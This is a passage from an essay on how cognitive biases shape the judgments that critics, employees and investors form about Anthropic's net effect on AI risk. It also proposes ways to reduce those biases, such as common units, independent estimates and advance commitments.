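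Uncertainty about an AI lab could work the same way. An employee with valuable shares might argue against counting much harm from acceleration because nobody knows how much a month of it does, yet treat an equally uncertain safety benefit as real. Somebody whose reputation depends on opposing Anthropic could dismiss the benefit as speculative while accepting a speculative estimate of the harm from each month. The uncertainty does not favour either conclusion, but each person can choose which estimate to doubt.

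### Critics, employees and investors

None of these experiments was about AI labs, so applying them to verdicts on Anthropic takes some guesswork. An outside critic is most likely to undervalue safety work if they see acceleration measured in months but alignment described in words, and gain nothing from a favourable verdict. A critic who mainly reads Anthropic's reports might overvalue it, because those reports put numbers on the safety work. Critics who work for a competitor also have a motive to undervalue it.

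Employees see the safety work directly and can compare it with earlier work, so they are less likely to overlook it. But their pay and their sense of being good people depend partly on that work being valuable, a pressure Zarkesh described after leaving. The pressure should be strongest for someone who would lose a lot by quitting, and weaker for someone with an equally good offer elsewhere. Grossman and Hua report that time pressure makes people more likely to remain ignorant of how they affect others, and people at a frontier lab work under a lot of it.

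Investors have a financial motive but see less of the research. Their easiest course may be never to ask how much harm a month of acceleration does, like the deciders who didn't click the button. An investor who compared several AI companies and chose the one with the best safety record is also likely to overestimate that record because of the optimizer's curse. After selling the shares, the investor would have less reason to defend the company.

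Employees and critics would disagree even if nobody were biased. Suppose Anthropic's true net effect is zero, people's estimates of it are scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, and people are willing to work there only if their estimate is positive. The average estimate would then be +0.8 points among those willing to join and −0.8 among everyone else. Doubling the standard deviation would double the gap. The gap between insiders and outsiders is therefore weak evidence that working at Anthropic changes people's minds. A change in one person's estimate after they join or leave would be better evidence, though it could also come from something they learned.

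Researchers could test for these biases by describing a fictional lab to several thousand people and randomly varying whether the description gives a number for the acceleration, the safety benefit, both or neither. They could also promise some participants a bonus if the lab did well. If the numbers changed the verdicts as much as they changed the promotion decisions, the verdicts would shift by more than 20 percentage points.

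### What would reduce the bias

The most direct remedy for quantification fixation is to describe both effects in the same way, ideally in percentage points of risk. Someone who can't defend a number for the safety benefit could instead describe both effects in words, since people in the promotion experiment made much the same choices whether both likelihoods were in words or both were in numbers. But words lose information about release dates, and percentage points require a value for each month, which readers may take more seriously than it deserves. Chicago Booth's *To sway someone's decision, use numbers* passes on the researchers' advice to stress the size of anything that people can't quantify. That could help an outside critic, but an employee who already overestimates the benefit would exaggerate it further.

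Publishing ranges lets readers work out how much to shrink each estimate, but it probably won't stop them from favouring the side with numbers. When Chang and colleagues gave a restaurant's price as $25 to $45 instead of $35, people still gave the price extra weight.

Additional estimates help more when their errors are independent. In the shrinkage example, one estimate of 1.5 points of benefit, with an error of 2, shrinks to 0.3. If four people using unrelated methods gave estimates that averaged 1.5 points, the error would halve and the estimate would shrink only to 0.75. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would shrink to 0.43, and if they all relied on the same mistaken assumption, the extra estimates would add nothing. Estimates from four alignment researchers who trained at the same lab may be closer in value to one independent estimate than to four.

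Giving separate results for easy, intermediate and hard alignment prevents people from combining the benefit in one scenario with the harm in another. It also lets readers who disagree about how hard alignment is apply their own probabilities to the same analysis. But three scenarios can't represent every possibility. For example, alignment might be easy for today's kind of model and extremely hard for its successor.

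The experiments on ignorance suggest another remedy, making the uncomfortable information hard to miss. Anthropic could send its staff an outside estimate of how much each new model speeds up AI along with the usual safety results, so they wouldn't have to look for one. The estimate should come from someone whose income doesn't depend on the answer, though an outsider would need access to confidential evidence. Changing what people see by default has had large effects in experiments with a few dollars at stake, but it might have less effect on people who have spent years forming a view.

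People can also write down in advance what would change their minds. Gilens and colleagues registered their hypotheses before collecting data and marked the ones they added later, so readers can tell which predictions came before the results. A supporter of Anthropic could commit to lowering their estimate of the chance of adoption from 0.3 to 0.1 if no rival adopts anything like its 14-day wait by the end of 2027. In the intermediate scenario, that would turn a gain of 0.09 points into a loss of 0.27. A critic who thinks Anthropic sped up AI by five months could agree to cut that estimate to one month if OpenAI's internal records showed that Anthropic hadn't affected the release of GPT-4. In the same scenario, that would turn a loss of 0.21 points into a gain of 0.39.

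Both commitments concern adoption or acceleration, where evidence could arrive within a few years. A useful commitment about alignment is harder to write because, until very powerful systems exist, a good result might be equally likely whether alignment is easy or extremely hard.
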